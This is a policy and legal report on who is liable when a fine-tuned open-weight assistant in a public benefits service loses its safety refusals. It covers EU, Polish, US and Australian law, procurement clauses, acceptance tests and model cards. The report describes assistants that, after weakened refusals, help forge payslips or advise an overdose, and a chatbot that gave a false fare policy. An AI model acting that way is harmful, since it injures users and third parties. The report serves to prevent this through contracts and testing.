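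Neither a contract nor national law may exclude or limit liability towards the injured person, even by capping damages, so the "as is" clause in the developer's licence and the assistant's terms of use are no defence against her claim. Such clauses may still affect contributions between businesses. The Directive specifically recognises agreements in which a manufacturer gives up its right to recover from a small software supplier, so a large integrator could agree to bear the whole cost of a defective LoRA supplement made by a ten-person firm.

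### The harms that count

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the destruction of private data. Compensation covers lost wages and other financial consequences of such damage. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Poland allows it for personal injury but not for damaged property or data.

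Most of what commonly goes wrong in a public service falls outside this list.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hospital costs and lost wages after dangerous advice | Yes |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes |
| Fear or humiliation without a medically recognised illness | No |
| A claimant's private files, permanently deleted by the software | Yes |
| A claimant's letters, leaked to strangers | No; data protection law applies |
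| Housing benefit lost because of a wrong answer about a deadline | No; the loss is purely financial |
| Worse treatment of claimants from one ethnic group | No; discrimination alone is not enough |
| Benefit paid out on a forged payslip | No; the loss is purely financial, and a ministry is not a natural person |

These exclusions limit what counts as a defect as well as what a claimant can recover. *Uzasadnienie* interprets the safety that people may expect as safety for life, health, property and data. An assistant that regularly gets deadlines wrong may be useless without being defective in this sense. If a claimant became clinically depressed after losing her benefit, her illness would be a covered type of damage, but she would still have to show that the product was unsafe, not just inaccurate.

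### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including for harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

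The loss of the proposal matters more for decisions about benefits than for the chatbot. An eligibility tool that wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group is high-risk under the AI Act, so the disclosure rule would have covered it. The chatbot probably would not have qualified. The proposal would not have imposed liability without fault, so a claimant would still have had to show what the ministry or contractor did wrong. Without it, claimants rely on national rules about fault and evidence, so two people with the same complaint about the same model may have very different chances of success in Warsaw and Lisbon.

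Members of the European Parliament have continued to discuss the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported later in October that lawmakers were divided over bringing back liability rules.

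## Claims against the state: Poland, the United States and Robodebt

No court appears to have decided a case about a fine-tuned open-weight model in a public service, or to have held a public body liable for its chatbot's answers. Anyone suing the state therefore has to rely on general rules about public liability and precedents about other kinds of failure. The woman who took too many tablets on the benefits assistant's advice might need those rules, because the ministry could fall outside product liability law. The precedent with the most similar facts concerns an airline.

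### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to Eve, a legal technology company, the chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and claim the discount within ninety days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt kept a screenshot. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

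In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* recounts. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects other courts to look to the business that deploys a chatbot when something goes wrong.

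Moffatt v. Air Canada was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But a ministry would have no better reason than Air Canada to call its assistant a separate legal entity. The case doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a ministry and its contractor, because Moffatt sued only the airline and the tribunal did not consider who had built the chatbot.

A ministry might instead try to attribute the answer to the model's developer. Google made a similar argument before a Munich court after its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) falsely linked two publishers to fraud. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that Google compared the summaries to ordinary search listings of other people's content, but the court treated them as Google's own, distinct content. Google plans to appeal the 28 May 2026 decision, according to ORF Middle East.

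Both cases concerned false statements, but an assistant that no longer refuses harmful requests can do harm with accurate information. Instructions for forging a payslip are dangerous because they work, so the visitor who follows them has not been misled. A landlord who accepts the forged payslip never used the assistant. The woman with the tablets is closer to Moffatt, since she relied on the answer and it hurt her. She would still need to persuade a court that the ministry had a duty to protect her health, not only to give her accurate information about housing benefit.

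### Poland: unlawful acts of public authority

Article 417 of Poland's Civil Code makes the State Treasury (the state as a party to lawsuits) liable for damage from an unlawful act or omission in the exercise of public authority. A local authority is liable for its own acts, so a town hall that runs an assistant on PLLuM would be the defendant instead of the ministry. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault. She can also recover purely financial losses, such as a benefit lost because of a wrong deadline, which product liability doesn't cover. But she must show that the state was exercising public authority and broke the law.

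An official who refuses someone a benefit clearly exercises public authority, but it is less clear whether an assistant does so by answering a general question. The Treasury could argue that charities and newspapers also explain benefit rules, and that the assistant's answers are not binding. A claimant could reply that she trusted the answer because it came from the state, in the same app that holds her identity card.

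Her argument would be stronger if the assistant had been handling her case. Poland's Code of Administrative Procedure requires authorities to properly inform the parties to a case and to see that ignorance of the law doesn't harm them. The mObywatel assistant gives general information outside any case, so a court might well decide that its answers are not acts of public authority.

Proving unlawfulness is probably harder for a lost refusal than for a wrong deadline. If an authority gives a party the wrong deadline, it breaches the duty to inform. No comparably specific rule requires a ministry's assistant to refuse to advise on taking an excessive dose of medicine, and the AI Act requires little of an information chatbot. The woman would have to rely on broad duties, such as the constitutional protection of life and health, and a court could find them too general to support her claim.

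If an AI tool recommends refusing a benefit and a caseworker signs the decision, the claimant can challenge the decision. Before she can claim damages for a final decision under Article 417¹, she generally needs a finding in separate proceedings that it was unlawful. This takes longer, but she doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

Under Article 417, if the state delegates a task of public authority to another legal entity by agreement, both are also jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can recover the full amount from either. This probably doesn't apply to most contractors that fine-tune models, because training a model and maintaining a server aren't exercises of public authority. It could apply if the ministry gave the contractor the job of assessing claims.

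When Article 417 doesn't apply, the claimant can use the ordinary rule in Article 415, which requires fault. She might prove fault by showing that officials launched the assistant without asking anyone to test it with harmful questions. The ministry could cite Article 429, which generally protects a person who entrusts a task to a professional from liability for harm the professional causes while doing it. That would help the ministry if the contractor made a mistake in fine-tuning, but would less clearly excuse the ministry's own decision to offer the assistant to the public without checking it. The claimant could also sue the contractor for its own fault or for supplying a defective product.

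### The United States: how both claims can fail

People can sue the US government only if it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for harm caused by the negligence of federal employees, if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where it happened. The act doesn't cover state or city agencies, which have their own rules, and it doesn't allow claims without fault.

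Suppose a federal agency ran the benefits assistant whose refusals the contractor's engineers weakened. The act does not count contractors as government employees. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal funding and rules do not make an organisation part of the government unless the government supervises its day-to-day operations. The woman would therefore need to show negligence by the agency's own staff, such as failing to ask for safety tests.

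The agency could then rely on the exception for *discretionary functions*. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether that kind of choice involves public policy. If an official chose to pay for more telephone staff instead of an output filter, the exception would probably protect the agency even if the decision was unwise. If a binding rule required a safety test and the official skipped it, the exception would not apply because the official had no choice. An agency with no rule on testing refusals may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that adopts a strict rule and breaks it.

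Another exception bars claims arising from misrepresentation. It would probably defeat a claim over a wrong deadline, similar to the one Moffatt won. The agency might also raise it against the woman with the tablets, because her injury resulted from an answer she was given.

A claimant also cannot easily make the government honour what its assistant told her. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man lost six months of disability payments after a federal employee gave him outdated advice on how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that the bad advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.

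The contractor has a possible defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a claim over a design defect fails if all these conditions are met:

- the government approved precise specifications;
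- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Most fine-tuning contractors would probably fail the first condition. A contract might require an assistant that answers questions about housing benefit but leave the training data and settings to the contractor. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the similar example of a contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the machine. The manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the defence doesn't apply.

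The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed these limits in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield who built a bomb there and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who tried to stop him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army had approved the man's employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, but its investigation mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Six of the nine justices held that Hencely could sue Fluor because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. The dissenters objected that a trial would probably lead a jury to judge military decisions, a concern that hardly applies to a benefits office.

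If the agency's contract required the model to keep its refusals and the contractor failed to preserve them, *Hencely* would therefore help the woman sue the contractor. The outcome could be different if the agency had controlled the details. Suppose the agency selected the model, approved the letters and the training settings, and rejected an output filter because it slowed the service. Suppose also that the contractor warned in writing that training might weaken the refusals, and the agency told it to proceed. The contractor could then rely on *Boyle*, and the agency could argue that it had made a policy choice. The woman might get nothing, even though both knew about the risk.

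| What happened | Claim against the agency | Claim against the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| The contract says nothing about refusals, and training weakens them | Probably fails | Can probably proceed |
| The contract requires refusals to survive, and the contractor loses them | Probably fails | Can probably proceed, as in *Hencely* |
| The agency approves every relevant detail after a warning | Probably fails | May fail under *Boyle* |
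| Agency staff fine-tune the model and skip a mandatory test | Can perhaps proceed, unless it counts as misrepresentation | There is no contractor |

The condition about warnings could also reward contractors for not testing their models, since they would find fewer dangers to report. But a specialist would struggle to claim ignorance of such a well-known effect. It isn't certain that *Boyle* covers a benefits assistant, because lower courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment. A contractor that operates the assistant might instead cite *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), which protects contractors for doing exactly what the government validly authorised.

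### Robodebt: unlawful debts on a large scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no language model, but it is the best-documented recent case of a government paying for harm from an automated public service. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. It divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as a sign of overpayment. The department then issued debts to people who couldn't disprove the discrepancy.

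Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. The system would average her earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight. She would then appear to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits.

The law required the department to use what people actually earned each fortnight. The federal judge Beach (2026) approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts.

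#### Ministers, officials and advisers

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned the need for legislative change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month omitted averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, as quoted by Beach, found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask about the contradiction.

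The Royal Commission also found that a later minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three officials. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

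Outside advisers had opportunities to expose the problem. Crikey (2023) reported that the consultancy PwC received A$853,859 for a review it never delivered, and later promised to return the money. The Royal Commission found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to provide the nearly finished report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for records of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC produced mentioned one. The anti-corruption commission cleared Campbell and others of corrupt conduct. The law firm Clayton Utz also gave advice on the scheme, but nobody finalised it or gave it to the head of the Department of Social Services, according to Lawyers Weekly.

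The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials who leave legal advice in draft should record their reasons. It also proposed creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing the rules and algorithms behind them for independent experts to examine. The recommendation on drafts would also suit safety tests. If a contractor's draft report shows that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the ministry should have to complete the report or explain why it didn't.

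#### What the government paid

The government cancelled the averaged debts and repaid what it had wrongly recovered. It also agreed to pay about A$112 million to settle a class action in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which some victims used to seek a better settlement. The new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides up to A$548.5 million more. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that helped fund the case. The rest covers legal and administrative costs.

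People who paid debts they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individually assessed payment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, relatives and others close to people who died can claim, if a Robodebt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to A$2.42 billion, so the New Daily's figure seems to include money the government was never entitled to collect.

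#### From unlawful debts to lost refusals

The claimants originally sued for negligence and for the return of money the government had taken without a legal basis. After the Royal Commission, they added *misfeasance in public office*. This requires an official to exceed their powers, to know that the act is unlawful or be recklessly indifferent to that, and to know that it will probably harm someone or be reckless about the risk. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether individual officials had committed misfeasance. Beach thought proving their state of mind would have been the main difficulty. He considered it clear that the government would have been liable for its officials' conduct if the claimants had succeeded.

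The government's responsibility for its officials would matter just as much in a case about weakened refusals, but most of the claims would be harder to make. A ministry that doesn't know what fine-tuning did to its assistant may be careless, but it is not deliberately breaking the law. If officials received test results showing that the assistant gave dangerous medical advice, and they still kept it online for two years, they would look more like the officials who continued Robodebt after 2017. Even then, running an unsafe information service might be within the ministry's legal powers, and then it could not be misfeasance. A claim for the return of money wouldn't help, because the ministry took no money from the woman with the tablets.

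A class action would also be harder to organise. Robodebt applied the same unlawful calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, and the government had a record of each debt. A model with weakened refusals may give dangerous advice to one person and refuse a similar request from another. The operator of a service such as mObywatel, which does not link conversations to users, could not easily identify who had received unsafe answers. Victims might never learn that others had the same experience, and might be too few to prompt a public inquiry like the one that produced the evidence against Robodebt.

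## Contracts between agencies and contractors

Before anyone is hurt, an agency can settle many of these questions by agreeing with its contractor on who tests the assistant's refusals, how many failures are acceptable and who fixes them. Governments often keep the details of their AI contracts private, as Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, so it is hard to know how often agencies do this.

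### An assistant for German officials

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, sells public bodies an assistant that answers questions about their documents, summarises them and drafts text. Aleph Alpha's product page, *Pharia Government Assistant*, lists Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model used for the assistant's chat function. STACKIT's *GovTech AI Assistant for public administration* offers Aleph Alpha's assistant as an online service or as software installed on the customer's own machines.

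The Pharia page describes how the service handles data. STACKIT hosts the service in the EU, data stays within the European Economic Area, and neither Aleph Alpha nor anyone else can read what officials upload. Aleph Alpha does not train models on officials' prompts, and answers about documents cite their sources. The page does not mention refusals or safety tests, or specify whether Aleph Alpha fine-tuned Llama. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as a chat model, so the assistant started from a model trained to refuse some requests, but a buyer cannot tell from the page whether it still refuses all of them.

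This may matter little while the users are officials who read each answer before acting on it. But the privacy promises make faults harder to notice, because Aleph Alpha cannot see the conversations. The chat history stays on each official's device, so the agency probably has no central record to search. An agency that buys such a service therefore has more reason to ask for test results in German before it signs. Some agencies may already have done so in unpublished contracts.

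### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public buyers can attach to a contract. The Commission describes it as a working document, not its official position. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. The benefits assistant probably belongs in that group, but it needs reliable refusals more than many high-risk systems do, so the ministry could reasonably start with the full version.

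| Clause | What the contractor must do | Would it catch weakened refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (article 2) | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, and test before delivery against thresholds set in advance | Yes, if one of the thresholds concerns refusals |
| Technical documentation (article 4) | Describe any pre-trained model and how the contractor modified it; supply signed test reports | Only if someone tested refusals |
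| Robustness and safety (article 8) | Take the measures that the parties list in an annex | Only if the annex covers refusals |
| Changes (article 11) | Assess the system again after a substantial modification | Often not, because planned retraining does not count |
| Corrective action (article 13) | Fix the system immediately on having reason to think that it breaches the clauses | Only after someone finds the problem |
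| Audit (article 20) | Cooperate with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification | Yes, if the auditor tests refusals, though perhaps months late |
| Indemnity (article 18) | Cover claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights | No |

Article 2 is the most useful of these. A request for help with a forged payslip is clearly foreseeable misuse, so the contractor has to consider it. But the contractor also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the clause does not specify who sets the thresholds. A contractor could set a threshold for accuracy on housing rules and meet it without ever asking the assistant a harmful question.

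The clauses also never require a comparison between the finished assistant and the model it came from. The contractor's first round of fine-tuning takes place before delivery, so it does not count as a modification. Later rounds count only if the contractor did not plan for them and they affect compliance or the system's purpose. The clause would require tests only if retraining had affected compliance, but the contractor has to run those tests to find out whether it has.

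Unless the parties agree otherwise, the contractor gets no extra fee for work under the clauses, so it pays for any repair. The indemnity would not cover the ministry if the woman who took too many tablets sued, because her claim would be for injury, not for a breach of data protection or a similar right.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the 2025 update as minor and finds that the official commentary does little to explain how to apply the clauses. The criticism seems fair when it comes to whether a model refuses harmful requests. The annexes for accuracy and safety are mostly blank, and a ministry that did not know fine-tuning can weaken refusals would have no reason to add a refusal test.

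### What US agencies must require

US federal rules put more weight on testing by the buyer. The memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets out what agencies must put in their AI contracts. It covers contracts put out to tender from 30 September 2025. It makes no exception for open-weight or fine-tuned models, so it would cover a benefits assistant that a contractor built on Llama for a federal agency. The contract terms would not apply if the agency's own engineers fine-tuned a model they had downloaded for free, because there would be no vendor.

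The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then require results detailed enough for someone else to check or reproduce, if practicable. These are good rules, but none of them requires a test of refusals. The memorandum encourages, but does not require, agencies to demand that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short.

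The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, a register entry from July 2026, still lists the memorandum on buying AI from the White House budget office (OMB), and two later documents add to that memorandum. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must supply scores on tests of accuracy and bias. These tests do not measure refusals.

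The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, adopted an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails. The government may also run its own automated tests, including for safety, and suspend the model at any time.

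Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests its model's refusals therefore has nothing to report. The reporting duty may also not cover the first version delivered, since a model that was weak from the start has not changed under the contract.

The clause defines open-weight models, and Llama fits the definition. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop or run the model and handle government data. These include a small firm that fine-tunes Llama on an agency's letters, but not Meta if it only published the weights.

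Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is minor. Zava notes that these periods may be shorter when an outside company withdraws the old model. Nobody can withdraw a copy of Llama from the contractor's own server, so this contractor would not have that reason to shorten the trial.

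When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and anything custom-made from it, including fine-tuned weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential letters, but it also destroys the version that a court or auditor would want to compare with the original. The agency should ask in writing for a copy of every version it put into service.

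### Terms to add

Neither the EU nor the US terms set a limit on how often an assistant may comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The ministry in the benefits example could add terms like these, in which the figures are only illustrations:

1. The contractor starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the exact version that the annex identifies by its checksum (a digital fingerprint of the file), and uses another model only with the ministry's written consent.
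2. After every round of fine-tuning, the contractor puts the same harmful and harmless questions to the original model and to the version it wants to install. It does this in every language the service offers, with the same filter and settings that the public will get.
3. In each language, the assistant may comply with at most 5 per cent of the harmful questions and refuse at most 5 per cent of the harmless ones.
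4. The contractor repeats the tests before every update to the model, the system prompt or the filter, even if the training code has not changed. No update goes live until the ministry accepts it.
5. If an installed version turns out to exceed a limit, the contractor itself, and not a subcontractor, restores the last accepted version within one working day and repairs the new one.

The two limits also protect the contractor, because a number is harder to reinterpret than a vaguely worded duty. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes a policy analyst's worry that officials could pressure a vendor by broadly interpreting the GSA clause's duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

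### One acceptance decision

Suppose the test has 400 harmful questions and 400 harmless ones that sound alarming. Because answers vary, the contractor asks each question three times and counts it as a failure if any answer is wrong. Five per cent of 400 is 20 failures, but many assistants with a higher true failure rate would pass a test that allowed 20. The ministry therefore allows only 12. An assistant with a true failure rate of 5 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of 12 or fewer failures.

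Because refusals can vary with the random seed, the contractor trains three versions on the same letters and safety examples. These are invented results:

| Version | Harmful questions it complied with (of 400) | Harmless questions it refused (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 4 | 6 |
| Run A | 9 | 8 |
| Run B | 11 | 19 |
| Run C | 31 | 5 |

The three runs complied with 17 harmful questions on average, or 4.25 per cent. That average is below the limit, but the public will use only one version, and run C is far over the limit. Run B refuses too many harmless questions. Its rate of 4.75 per cent is below the limit, but too close for a test of this size to show that the true rate is also below it.

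Only run A passes, but the ministry shouldn't accept it yet, because a contractor that picks the best of several versions may be picking the luckiest. If all three had a true harmful compliance rate of 5 per cent, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would pass the harmful half of the test. So the ministry tests run A on 800 new questions that its caseworkers wrote and the contractor has never seen. Run A complies with 7 of the harmful questions and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. The ministry reads all 17 failures, finds that the seven unsafe answers did not all go to people asking about overdoses, and accepts run A. If they had, it should have rejected run A despite the total.

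The agency has accepted one file, not the contractor's method. Three runs are too few to establish how often the method passes, but if a third of runs pass in general, the contractor would need about six for a 91 per cent chance that at least one does. That isn't much of a burden with short LoRA runs.

A contractor could fairly complain that the test is strict. An assistant with a true harmful compliance rate of 3 per cent, well within the limit, would fail about four times in ten. The ministry could remedy this with a longer test of 1,000 harmful questions that allows 38 failures, which the same assistant would pass more than nine times in ten.

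### Small contractors and agencies without engineers

A ministry's lawyers may want the contractor to accept unlimited liability for losses caused by the model's bad answers. A firm with ten employees cannot do this. It would have to decline the contract or sign a promise it could not keep, because a large claim would bankrupt it.

That is a good argument against unlimited indemnities but a weak one against the terms above, which only require the contractor to test and repair a model it fine-tuned itself. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original also protects the contractor from blame for someone else's work. If the ministry insisted on a model that was over the limit before fine-tuning, the ministry should pay to replace it.

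A reasonable contract would require the contractor to fix its own faults at its own expense, but cap the compensation it owes the ministry at an amount it can insure. GSA set a similar cap for one kind of cost. According to Will, if the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes at most 25 per cent of the order's value towards shutting the system down. The cap on compensation should not apply if the contractor hid or invented test results, and it would not limit an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive.

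A ministry without technical staff can still do some of this checking itself. Caseworkers can write the questions and judge the answers, and the rule for passing is a simple count. The ministry needs someone with technical skills to confirm that the contractor has installed the file that passed, and to check any automatic judge that marks the answers. The EU clauses allow it to hire an independent auditor for this, at its own expense. It also covers the contractor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach.

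A town hall may be unable to afford even that. It could use an assistant that a larger agency has already tested, as long as it doesn't fine-tune the model again, or it could have its staff read every answer before a citizen sees it. If it can do neither, it shouldn't put a fine-tuned chatbot on its website.

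## Records that show who changed a model and what was tested

A town hall that borrows an assistant from a larger agency needs to know whether it is installing the version the agency tested. Journalists, auditors and injured people need similar information when something goes wrong. They rarely see the contract, so they depend on the records the agency, the contractor and the developer publish.

### From a harmful answer to a responsible party

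Suppose a journalist has a screenshot, dated 14 March, in which the benefits assistant explains how to forge a payslip. She first has to find out which model version, filter and system prompt were in use that day. She then needs to know which model that version started from, what rounds of training it has had since, and who carried out each round and for whom. Test results from before and after each round would show in which round refusals weakened. If the contractor retrained the assistant on 2 March and compliance with harmful requests rose from 2 to 14 per cent, she can ask about the contractor's work and ask the ministry why it accepted the update.

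An agency can record which version of a model gave an answer without recording who asked the question. The mObywatel assistant does not link conversations to users, but it could still print a short version code under each answer, and a screenshot would preserve the code.

The most common public record is the *model card*, a description of the model that its developer publishes with the weights. It usually doesn't cover services built on the model, so it can show the model's history but not which version a service was running on a given date.

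### Three model cards

The Polish ministry used one description for all 18 first-generation PLLuM models, including the instruct versions, which had no safety stage. The table compares the information in that description for users of the 12B chat and instruct versions with INSAIT's card for the largest BgGPT 3.0 model.

| | PLLuM 12B chat | PLLuM 12B instruct | BgGPT 3.0, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 | Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 | "Gemma 3", without the version |
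| Data | Amounts and broad types | Amounts and broad types | Only the dates at which the data ends |
| Training steps | Outlined | Outlined, including a safety stage that this version skipped | None; the merge appears only in the announcement |
| Safety tests | Mentioned, not identified | Mentioned, not identified | None |
| Results before and after | None | None | None |
| Known limits | Invented facts, bias, long texts | The same | None |
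| Contact | General address | General address | None |

The PLLuM description is much the better of the two. In early 2025 Kocoń and colleagues used it to list the exact parent and licence of every model, which showed that the Polish models began from base versions. Readers still had to consult the research paper to learn how often a version refuses harmful requests. Such gaps are common. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that developers filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations far less often than the section on training.

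Later PLLuM cards give more detail about the training but still no results. The August 2025 card for the 70B chat version, from Kocoń and colleagues, lists 40,194 preference pairs for training and 8,168 for evaluation, and includes safety as one of seven criteria that annotators applied. The card could have reported the model's results on the evaluation pairs in one more line. The Institute of Slavic Studies PAS says the newest generation has full documentation, including "quality evaluation metrics". If those metrics cover refusals, they belong on the card, because town hall staff would look there.

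### One text for many models

Using the same description for several models saves work, but it also attaches claims to models they don't fit. The card for the December 2025 base model, by Kocoń and colleagues, describes using about 60,000 preference pairs to train "the models" to give safer answers, but a base model has had no such training. *PLLuM 12B base 2508* introduces a 12B model with a summary of two 70B models, apparently because someone copied the text and changed only the name.

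Such errors can spread to other companies' pages. Featherless rents out access to open-weight models, and its page *PLLuM 12B instruct 2412* (2025) lists "Safety and Balance" among the instruct version's capabilities. The page credits the Polish preference data, which was used only to train the chat versions. A contractor who relied on the page would believe it was buying a safeguard that the model doesn't have.

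Outside reviewers can also miss which model another was built from. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviews the training-data summaries that EU law requires. Its entry *PLLuM 2512 Base* classes the newest 12B base model as new rather than fine-tuned, although the ministry's own summary names Mistral Nemo as its origin. The label is defensible if "fine-tuned" excludes continued pre-training, but it gives readers no reason to look for Mistral's part in the model. AIAL had not yet scored the summary.

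The research paper also has gaps. In one table, Kocoń and colleagues put question marks in place of the learning rate and batch size for both 8x7B instruct models. The same table lists the openly licensed 8x7B instruct model as trained from the non-commercial base model, while another table gives Mistral's original as its base. This may be a mistake, but if the first table is right, a company that relies on the open licence is using a model trained on texts that were cleared only for research.

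### Forms that public bodies complete

Governments have designed several forms that could fill these gaps.

| Record | Who completes it | Is it compulsory? | Fine-tuning and lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form (EU code of practice) | Providers of general-purpose models that sign the code | The code is voluntary; the duty to document is law, with an exemption for many open-source models | Field for parent models; none for a change in refusals |
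| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act) | Mainly public bodies that use high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Covers risks to people in general |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (UK) | The public body that uses the tool | Yes for central departments and some other bodies, by policy rather than statute | Fields for model, version, performance and risks; none for a comparison with the parent |
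| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | The federal department responsible for the system | Yes, for systems that make or support administrative decisions | Question on whether a log records all changes; none on refusals |
| AI bill of materials | Whoever builds or supplies the system | Usually only if a contract requires it | Can list the parent, each change and test results |

The EU's Model Documentation Form comes closest to recording how a model was derived from others. It has one field for the models that the provider modified and another for evidence of authenticity, such as a checksum. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. But the form goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model, usually on request, so the journalist would not see it and outsiders cannot check how well providers complete it. Nobody would complete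 one for the benefits assistant's fine-tuned model, because an afternoon of training doesn't make the contractor a model provider.

The fundamental rights impact assessment requires a public body to describe how it will use a system, whom the system could harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The body must then notify the supervisory authority. A ministry that took the assessment of an eligibility tool seriously would want to know how fine-tuning had changed the model, but it could complete the assessment without finding out. The duty does not yet apply, so compliance can't be audited. An information chatbot will probably never need an assessment, because it isn't high-risk.

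The British standard would cover the benefits assistant because it applies to tools that deal directly with the public as well as those that influence decisions. The body using the tool publishes the record on a government website, with the supplier's name and role. The standard's main weakness has been poor compliance. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory for departments, though the number has grown since. Even a complete record could fail to reveal the problem, because a ministry could truthfully enter "Llama 3.1 8B" as the model and "92 per cent of housing questions correct" as its performance.

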